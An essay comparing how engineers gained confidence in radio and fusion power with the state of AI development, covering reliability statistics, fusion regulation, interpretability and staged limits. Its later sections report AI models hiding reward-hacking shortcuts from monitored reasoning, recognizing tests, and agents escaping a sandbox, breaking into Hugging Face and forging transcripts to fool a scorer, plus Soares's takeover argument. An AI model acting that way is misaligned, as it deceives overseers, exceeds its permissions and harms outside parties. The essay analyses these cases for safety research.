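After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, an engineer can give only even odds that it will last another 1,000. American regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years. To get even odds on a billion hours from testing alone, engineers would have to run the system without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

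Confidence at this level therefore has to come mostly from other sources. Littlewood and Strigini list several that engineers use outside software, including a well-understood theory of how the design behaves, tests under harsher conditions than the device will face in use, and close similarity to earlier designs. A good record with other products adds less confidence than one might expect. If a method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and the engineer had no opinion of it beforehand, the chance that it fails next time is still 1 in 12.

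### Theory and trials together

A theory can also be wrong. If the calculated risk of failure is one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the calculation omits something important, that figure means very little. A cautious engineer would assume that the device will fail if the calculation is wrong, and put the risk at about 1 percent.

Theory and trials together can support a much stronger claim than either can alone. Suppose the engineer is 99 percent sure of the theory, and the device then passes 50 trials. If the theory is wrong, a device that fails often would probably have failed by now, and one that fails rarely will probably pass the next trial. In the worst case, where the device would fail about 2 percent of the time if the theory were wrong, the risk on the next trial is about 1 in 14,000. Without a theory, the same 50 trials would show only that the failure rate was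 below 6 percent.

This depends on whether the engineer's 99 percent confidence is justified. The forecasts for the 1954 bomb tests were far less reliable than that. Such confidence in a theory is justified when its predictions have been correct under conditions similar to the new ones, and checking those predictions requires trials.

### Why a redesign resets the count

A device's record of running without failures applies only to the version that earned it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. Only a long run without failures after the fix can show that the fix worked. Even in a mechanical structure, strengthening one part can shift the strain to another part that can't bear it.

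A change resets only part of the track record if the parts hardly affect one another, because the track record of the unchanged parts still applies. This is why they recommend small changes, simple designs and safety systems that are separate from the main controls.

Engineers who improve a device quickly have trouble proving that it is safe. If they change the design after every 1,000 trials, no version gets more than 1,000 trials, so they can never show a failure rate below about 3 in 1,000. Even if none of the roughly 10,000 pulses of Helion's Trenta did any harm, that record would only put Trenta's rate of harmful pulses below about 1 in 3,300. This limit would not carry over to its successor, which is larger and runs on different fuel.

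Fixing faults also brings smaller and smaller gains, because the most frequent faults show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control program, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large programs, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

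### Radio, once ships relied on it

Early radio could advance quickly because its failures hurt hardly anyone. A ship whose receiver broke was no worse off than a ship without one. Failures became more dangerous when crews and passengers started to count on radio for rescue.

On the night of April 14, 1912, the steamer *Californian* stopped among ice in the North Atlantic, and its only radio operator tried to warn the nearby *Titanic*. The strong signal drowned out the shore station the *Titanic*'s operator was working with, and he told the *Californian* to shut up. The *Californian*'s operator went to bed shortly before the *Titanic* hit an iceberg. The *Carpathia*, nearly 60 miles away, received the distress call only because its one operator was still up. It rescued about 700 people, and about 1,500 died.

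Operators already knew that spark transmitters interfered with one another, and it was obvious that one person couldn't listen day and night, so more physics would not have helped much. A 1910 law required large passenger ships in American waters to carry radio, but not to keep a constant watch. In July 1912, Congress required a constant watch and a second operator.

The Radio Act followed in August. It required licences for stations and operators, gave distress calls priority and restricted amateurs to the short waves that nobody else wanted. Spark transmitters sent quickly fading bursts that caused interference, so the act also required each swing of the wave to be at least about 82 percent as strong as the one before.

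Congress regulated ship radio about a decade after ships began to carry it, and people died because of the delay. But without radio, the *Carpathia* would not have come to the *Titanic*'s aid, so keeping radio off ships until physicists could explain it would also have led to deaths.

### What can go wrong in a fusion plant

A fusion plant can't run away as a fission reactor can. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026) explains that fusion stops unless the machine keeps the plasma hot, dense and confined. A fission reactor needs working controls to stop the reaction, and its fuel gives off enough heat afterwards to need emergency cooling. Parts of a fusion machine also give off heat after shutdown, but the Commission doesn't expect them to need an emergency system. The plasma also contains very little fuel. At ITER's planned density, the whole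 plasma weighs about a third of a gram.

The tritium fuel stored outside the plasma is a larger hazard. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen. Its radiation can't penetrate skin, but people can breathe tritium in or drink it in water, and it seeps into metal. A plant producing 500 megawatts of fusion power around the clock would burn about 77 grams a day, so it must keep a supply on site. The Commission gives 4,000 grams as the most tritium ITER will hold. Companies have told the Commission to expect roughly 500 to 1,000 grams (5 to 10 million curies) at their plants.

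Neutrons from the plasma also make the machine itself radioactive, and more so the longer it runs. Where the plasma touches the wall, it can produce dust that contains tritium and radioactive metal. The Commission expects a credible accident to expose a person outside the site to less than 1 rem, about as much as Americans get from natural sources in three years.

No commercial fusion plant has ever run, so this figure comes from calculation. The calculation is more trustworthy than a prediction of the plasma's behaviour, because a plant can't release more tritium than it holds. The remaining uncertainties are how much of the tritium would escape, in what form, and where the wind would carry it.

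### Disruptions

The most likely serious accident in a tokamak is a disruption, which mainly threatens the machine. One common cause is a tearing mode, in which the magnetic field lines break and reconnect in a new pattern. In AIP's *Artificial intelligence brings us closer to realizing the promise of nuclear fusion* (2026), the physicist Stuart Benjamin describes how a magnetic bubble grows inside the plasma, stops the plasma's rotation and finally throws it against the wall. Physics-based models predict the start of a tearing mode poorly because it depends on a delicate balance that other brief instabilities can upset. Researchers now train machine-learning programs on records from many past plasmas to give a warning and adjust the controls.

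This prediction relies on a fitted pattern, which may not hold for a larger machine. The consequences of a disruption also get worse with size. With the figures used earlier, ITER's plasma loses 87 megawatts and holds its heat for 3.6 seconds, so it stores about 310 megajoules, the energy of 75 kilograms of TNT. A disruption can release most of this within milliseconds. If designers double every dimension and keep the pressure the same, the plasma stores eight times as much energy but the wall has only four times the area, so each square metre takes twice the energy.

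Crews can still learn about disruptions fairly safely. They can start with a low current, which makes disruptions milder, and raise it as they find out what the walls can take. They can also run on ordinary hydrogen or deuterium before introducing tritium, while the vessel is much less radioactive and easier to repair. ITER's engineers plan to fire shattered frozen pellets into a plasma that is about to disrupt, so that the plasma gives off its energy as light over the whole wall instead of burning one spot.

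### How the United States and Britain regulate fusion

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to choose whether to regulate fusion under its rules for reactors or its rules for radioactive materials, which cover things like medical isotopes and industrial irradiators. Its staff recommended a mixture, in which the more hazardous designs could fall under the reactor rules, according to *Fusion Energy Regulation in the United States* (2026), a paper from the environmental group CATF. In April 2023 the commissioners chose the materials rules for all the designs then under consideration, and told the staff to come back to them if a design turned out to be much more dangerous. Congress wrote the choice into law in 2024.

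Under these rules, requirements depend mainly on how much radioactive material a site holds. An applicant with less than 20,000 curies of unsealed tritium, about 2 grams, doesn't have to analyse the off-site effects of a release. An applicant with more must either show that nobody off-site would receive more than 1 rem or submit an emergency plan. The companies estimate that a commercial plant would hold at least 250 times the threshold. CATF notes that reviewers will focus on how the operator handles radioactive material and will not independently check the whole design.

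The Commission published its proposed fusion rule in February 2026 and took comments until late May. The rule was not yet final in late November 2026, and the law requires a final version by the end of 2027. Meanwhile, the Commission is rewriting the general rules that the fusion rule depends on. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists the Commission's final radiation protection rules for February 2027 and its final rules on radioactive materials for March.

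Forty states can license radioactive materials under agreements with the Commission, and some have already issued fusion licenses. In June 2026 Tennessee became the first state to have its own rules for fusion machines, as World Nuclear News' *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations* (2026) reports. On August 31 it licensed Type One Energy, which plans to build a prototype stellarator and then a 400-megawatt power plant near Oak Ridge, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026). Washington State had licensed Helion's Orion before that.

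Britain has gone further in separating fusion from fission. Section 156 of the Energy Act 2023 exempts fusion plants from the nuclear site licence that fission plants need, unless the site also has a nuclear reactor. The Health and Safety Executive, which oversees ordinary workplaces, regulates safety. The environmental regulators control radioactive material and waste, as they already did for the Joint European Torus, according to the Environment Agency's *Regulating fusion* (2021). British officials had considered accidents severe enough to break open the machine, and concluded that the worst would be comparable to accidents at other large industrial sites.

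Lighter rules for fusion than for fission seem justified, because the physics limits how bad an accident can be. *The Fusion Framework*, a comment from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports the American proposal, calls this approach the most sensible near-term solution. American states have also regulated fusion experiments safely for more than 25 years, but that record is a weaker argument for lighter rules, because it comes from laboratory machines with a few grams of tritium rather than a plant with 500 grams.

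The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects to revise its guidance within a year of the first commercial fusion machine's start, according to its report to Congress, *All Planned NRC Rulemaking Activities Related to Fusion Machines* (2026). It would then begin writing rules for certifying designs that companies want to mass-produce. Starting with one machine is sensible, but one year is too short to reveal faults caused by long exposure to neutrons. If a certified design has such a fault, every copy will have it.

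### The cost of delay

Waiting has victims as well, though they are harder to identify. Suppose a new technology would save *B* lives a year, and a further *t* years of testing would lower the chance of an accident that kills *H* people from *p*₀ to *p*₁. The testing saves more lives than it costs if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *B* × *t*

If the technology saves 1,000 lives a year, and one more year of testing cuts the chance of an accident that kills 50,000 people from 3 percent to 1 percent, the delay loses as many lives as the testing is expected to save. Testing brings smaller gains as it goes on, so there is usually a point after which more of it does more harm than good. But the formula is only as reliable as the estimate of *H*, the harm an accident would do. If builders can't put a limit on the worst accident, they can't show that they have tested enough.

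A device also doesn't have to be nearly perfect to be worth using. Littlewood and Strigini, who were sceptical of most claims of very high reliability, gave robotic surgery as an example. Human surgeons make mistakes fairly often, so a moderately reliable robot could lower the risk to patients, and it could operate where a surgeon can't.

The people who gain from faster development do not always bear its risks. Britain is considering weaker environmental protections to speed up construction of its fission plants, which tend to run late and over budget. Carbonez (2026), in *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development*, reports that this has raised questions about damage to ecosystems.

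Building sooner can make a technology safer, because some faults appear only in use. People learn very little during a pause in which nobody runs experiments. Commercial flying became very safe over decades as investigators studied each crash and engineers changed the aircraft. Radio operators would not have learned about crowded frequencies from a laboratory with one transmitter.

This is a good argument for running trials, but not always for running them faster. Builders learn from an accident only if someone survives to investigate it, the builder reports it, and there is time to change the next design.

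Safety rules have so far caused little of the delay in fusion. ITER is late because of engineering and politics, and Helion missed its 2024 target for net electricity even though regulators had allowed it to run its prototype. Rules could matter more once a plant works and companies want to build many copies. Ten plants running for one year provide as many plant-years of experience as one plant running for ten, but none of their walls will have been exposed to neutrons for ten years. The owners could still build the ten early, as long as they inspect the oldest plant often and can afford to shut down the others if the oldest develops a fault.

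## The argument applied to artificial intelligence

In artificial intelligence, builders are far ahead of the people trying to explain what they have built. Both sides of the argument over how fast to develop the technology cite the history of engineering.

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers begin with random numbers. They have the network predict the next word of a text, calculate how a slight change in each number would affect the error, and adjust all the numbers slightly to reduce it. They repeat this process, called gradient descent, over an enormous amount of text. Developers choose the network's layout, the text and the procedure, but nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows.

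### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at a major machine-learning conference and told the audience that their field had become a form of alchemy. He said researchers did not know why some algorithms worked and others didn't, and had no rigorous way to choose between designs (Hutson 2018, *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?*). In one of his examples, adding the same numbers in a different order could lead gradient descent to a very different result. The order can change the sum slightly because computers round numbers, and some networks were sensitive even to these small differences.

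Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that engineers' inventions have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding." He cited the telescope, the steam engine, the airplane and the computer as examples, and said "radio and data communication preceded information theory."

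Radio came before information theory, the mathematics of how much information a noisy channel can carry, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. But the example is easy to misread, because Marconi relied on electromagnetic theory, which came about thirty years before radio. AI developers similarly have the calculus behind gradient descent, but no theory that predicts what a trained network will do.

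LeCun had better evidence from his own field. He wrote that researchers had largely abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training would settle on a good solution, even though it often did. They preferred methods that came with proofs, much as physicists before Marconi had preferred short waves because of a formula.

LeCun's list is still weak evidence about safety, because it contains only successes and leaves out the harm they caused. Boiler explosions killed more than 2,500 people on American steamboats alone. But he was defending a way of doing research, and he didn't discuss how quickly anyone should use the results.

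Rahimi partly agreed with this, even though he had used the word "alchemy". In his *Response to Yann LeCun* he wrote that alchemical approaches "speed us up," and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would help newcomers. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which he wrote with Ben Recht, says that the rigour they wanted was mostly better experiments, and that they were not asking the field to slow down. The experiments they wanted resemble Durand and Lesley's systematic propeller tests, which didn't require a theory of how propellers work.

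*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a theorist's blog post on the dispute, makes a more worrying comparison, to codes and ciphers before Shannon. The designer of a cipher knows only that nobody seems to have broken it yet, whereas an astronomer can see whether a telescope works.

### Is this ignorance unprecedented?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that people are right to be alarmed that developers don't understand their own AI systems, because "this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology."

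This isn't literally true. Drug companies sold aspirin for seven decades before anyone explained how it works, and no one ever fully explained Marconi's coherer. Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant, since developers set the conditions but don't design the resulting structure. But farmers bred crops and animals for thousands of years before anyone understood genetics.

A narrower and more convincing claim is that developers of a language model don't have a full list of what it can do. For example, Amodei says the only way to find out whether any trick will get a model past its safeguards is to discover one by trial. People who used a coherer, by contrast, didn't know why it worked, but they knew the one thing it did.

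AI developers also have an advantage that de Forest lacked with the audion, because they can read every number inside their device. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, distinguishes being unable to look inside a system from not yet understanding what is there. He points out that biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about how it works.

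Researchers have made some progress in reading these numbers. Anthropic found more than 30 million patterns of activity in one medium-sized model that each correspond to a recognizable concept. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case the researchers have found at most about 3 percent. They have also traced some short chains of reasoning. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the pattern for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which helps activate the one for Austin. This is a real mechanism, but it explains only one of the model's answers.

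### AI and the five conditions

AI meets some of the conditions for progress by trial very well and others badly.

| Condition | AI | Similar earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap trials | Yes for using a model, no for training a large one | Tokamak shots and tokamaks |
| Quick results | Yes, except for delayed harm | X-rays |
| Success easy to measure | Yes for skills, no for trustworthiness | The audion |
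| Small changes, small effects | Partly | The audion |
| Limited harm from failure | Mostly so far, with no known upper limit | Castle Bravo |

Developers can cheaply ask a model thousands of questions overnight, but training one costs much more. Heninger estimated in early 2025 that it took about a billion dollars to make something impressive in AI, roughly the same as in fusion. Developers can try ideas on small models first, but they must then extrapolate the results to large ones.

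Gradient descent works because a slight change to a model's parameters usually changes the error only slightly, but changes to the training procedure can have much larger effects. In one of Rahimi's examples, a change in rounding turned a setting of 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero. He and Recht later conceded that this was an ordinary software bug, but their example about the order of addition was not.

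Measurement is a more serious problem. A developer can easily check whether a model solved an equation, but not whether it will behave well when no one is checking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In a small training run at Google, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts, or ways of scoring well without really doing the task, was accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

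If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The run was small and not part of any product, so the effect might differ in a larger run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

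Models can also behave differently during a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activity into text. One network writes a description of the activity, a second tries to reconstruct it from the description alone, and researchers train both until the reconstruction is close. With this method, Anthropic found signs that Claude thought it was being tested in about 26 percent of problems from a standard coding exam, but in less than 1 percent of ordinary use. Claude rarely said so in its written reasoning.

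If the model recognizes the trials as tests and acts differently in them, even 30,000 trials without a failure may provide almost no evidence of how it behaves in use. Developers can respond by making tests more realistic or by examining the model's internal activity directly. Examining internal activity can work even if the model doesn't behave naturally during tests, as long as that activity is translated accurately into terms people can understand.

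### A test that escaped

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from their isolated computers during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation by two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research. Their staff spent six days at OpenAI and worked mostly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written.

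METR found that the agents had looked for ways to forge or delete these transcripts, because they expected a scorer to read them. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful forgeries. All were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. Investigators of earlier technologies didn't have this problem, because machines such as boilers couldn't tamper with their own instruments.

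The physicist Barak Shoshany cited the incident as proof that containment and monitoring don't work. Henry replies that the monitoring was never tried. OpenAI estimated afterwards that its current monitoring system, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Even if that estimate is right, the containment failed in a test whose risks the company thought it had limited.

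The harm from this failure was limited, but it is hard to say how bad a future failure could be. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but can't recall copies that other people have downloaded or stolen. In fusion, the amount of tritium on the site limits the damage from an accident, but no one has found a comparable limit for AI.

### Soares and the first critical try

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute fears an AI failure that no one could reverse. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares (2023) accepts that engineers can build powerful AI without a theory of how it thinks, and considers this the danger. He expects training to produce systems whose goals only loosely match what their makers wanted, and thinks the chances of correcting this are poor without a "science of artificial minds."

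His central argument is about extrapolating from safe tests. Suppose a country is considering making Bob its dictator, and first lets him play dictator of his town. Bob may behave well there because the townspeople can still remove him, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI system that could really take control would be in a situation that no safe test had reproduced, and developers would be relying on a theory to predict its behaviour from the tests.

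Theories often fail in situations unlike those in which they were tested. Newton's mechanics made accurate predictions for two centuries, but it fails near the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. Successful trials usually make a theory more trustworthy, but they don't help if its error would appear only in the new situation.

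One reply is that there may never be a single critical try. Developers could restrict what a system can reach and loosen the restrictions gradually, so that each step requires only a small extrapolation. This would help with faults that grow steadily, but less with a system that behaves well until it has the power to behave badly. Another reply is that Soares's prediction about the goals of future systems is an untested theory about conditions no one has observed. That is true, but the uncertainty doesn't help a developer who has to show that the risk is small.

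Soares also argues that understanding AI will make it more powerful, probably before it makes it safer, because anyone who learns how a system works will see how to improve it. The audion's history supports this argument, since removing the gas made it both more reliable and a much better amplifier. But some knowledge mainly helps with safety. Teller's calculation about igniting the atmosphere did not make the bomb more powerful. Similarly, a tool that detects when a model is hiding something may not show anyone how to build a better model.

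A reader of the essay objected that the Wright brothers solved control only after building much better gliders, so safety researchers can't hold back progress until control is solved. The Wrights did improve their gliders and their control together, but they did so in trials they were likely to survive.

Soares's last obstacle is political. Regulators who had to license each advance would hear many confident claims and have no established science for judging them. The directors of the first Atlantic cable had this trouble with only two rival experts. Soares would trust licensing more if competing teams could prove their understanding, for instance by predicting a system's strange faults before anyone found them. This is a good standard, provided that someone records the predictions in advance, because forecasts can shift after the event, as the laser-fusion forecast did when it rose from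 about 50 to 74 percent. Soares doesn't expect the field to meet this standard in time, so he recommends stopping entirely instead of pausing for more research.

### Explaining enough to catch faults

Amodei had hoped that researchers' understanding of AI could catch up with its development. He wrote in 2025 that Anthropic aimed to examine models' internal workings and "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and that something like a medical scanner for AI was likely within five to ten years. He also worried that AI might advance too quickly for this research to keep up.

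In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work inside, announced that it had moved away from trying to explain them completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers can't count on reading it. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people need to find out why. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier, made partly because a simple method had worked better than more complex ones in one case.

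This is a retreat from science-first research, but a partial explanation can still be useful. Tokamak crews learned to produce H-mode reliably long before anyone could simulate how it begins. Anthropic already uses translations of its models' internal activity in its monitoring, though Lindsey says the tools are not reliable enough to be the main defence. The team may also need to check its tools again for each new model.

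A few researchers still hope for a theory. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the plan of the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit. Its researchers want to watch a model's structure form during training, use what they learn to calculate how often the model would fail catastrophically, and then train it to lower that rate. Unlike testing, this method might let them estimate the rate of a very rare failure without observing one.

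The plan needs mathematical tools that don't yet exist in the form it requires. The final step also carries the same risk as Google's accidental penalty. If the calculation misses some kinds of failure, training against it could leave a model that fails mostly in those ways.

### Gradual release and staged limits

OpenAI and other developers have long defended gradual release, in which they put a model into use, watch what goes wrong, fix it and then release a stronger one. The history of radio supports part of their case, since some faults, such as crowded frequencies, appear only in use. Gradual release also gives other people time to adapt, and a widely used model quickly builds up a long record of use.

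But each new model starts a new track record, as a redesigned machine does. Every copy has the same faults, so releasing a model to millions of people is one large step even if it is only slightly better than the last. Gradual release also doesn't protect anyone from accidents that happen before release. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI had not intended to sell.

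On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on how far their systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even a well-designed AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control."

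A limit requires a measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better.

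Perplexity is easy to calculate, and models that predict text better are usually more capable. But developers also train models by rewarding success at tasks, which can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. A small improvement in perplexity might also bring a large increase in danger, much as a slightly better fusion capsule can produce many times as much energy near ignition. Developers could therefore use perplexity to set a rough limit on the size of each step, but they would still need to test what a model does.

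### Racing and sharing

Staged limits also depend on rivals keeping to them. Heninger thinks the fusion and AI industries have fairly similar incentives but have chosen different cultures. AI companies talk openly about winning a race, while most fusion researchers say they will be happy if anyone succeeds. In 1969, during the Cold War, Soviet scientists invited a British team to Moscow to measure the temperature of their best tokamak, and the measurements confirmed the Soviet results. Similar outside checks would help with Soares's problem of telling good claims from bad ones.

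Readers of Heninger's essay replied that the incentives for developing AI and fusion are not so similar. A company with the best AI can use it to build the next one, so a small lead could grow, whereas a fusion plant doesn't help a company design the next one. Heninger answered that no one knows whether an AI lead would grow, and that very cheap energy could also transform the economy.

Another reader recalled that AI research used to be more cooperative. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and its competitors built on it. This supports Heninger's view that an industry's culture can change. But another commenter thought AI became competitive when companies saw that it worked, and fusion hasn't reached that point. Heninger predicts that Commonwealth Fusion Systems will keep supplying its superconducting tape to at least three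 other fusion start-ups even after SPARC exceeds a gain of 5.
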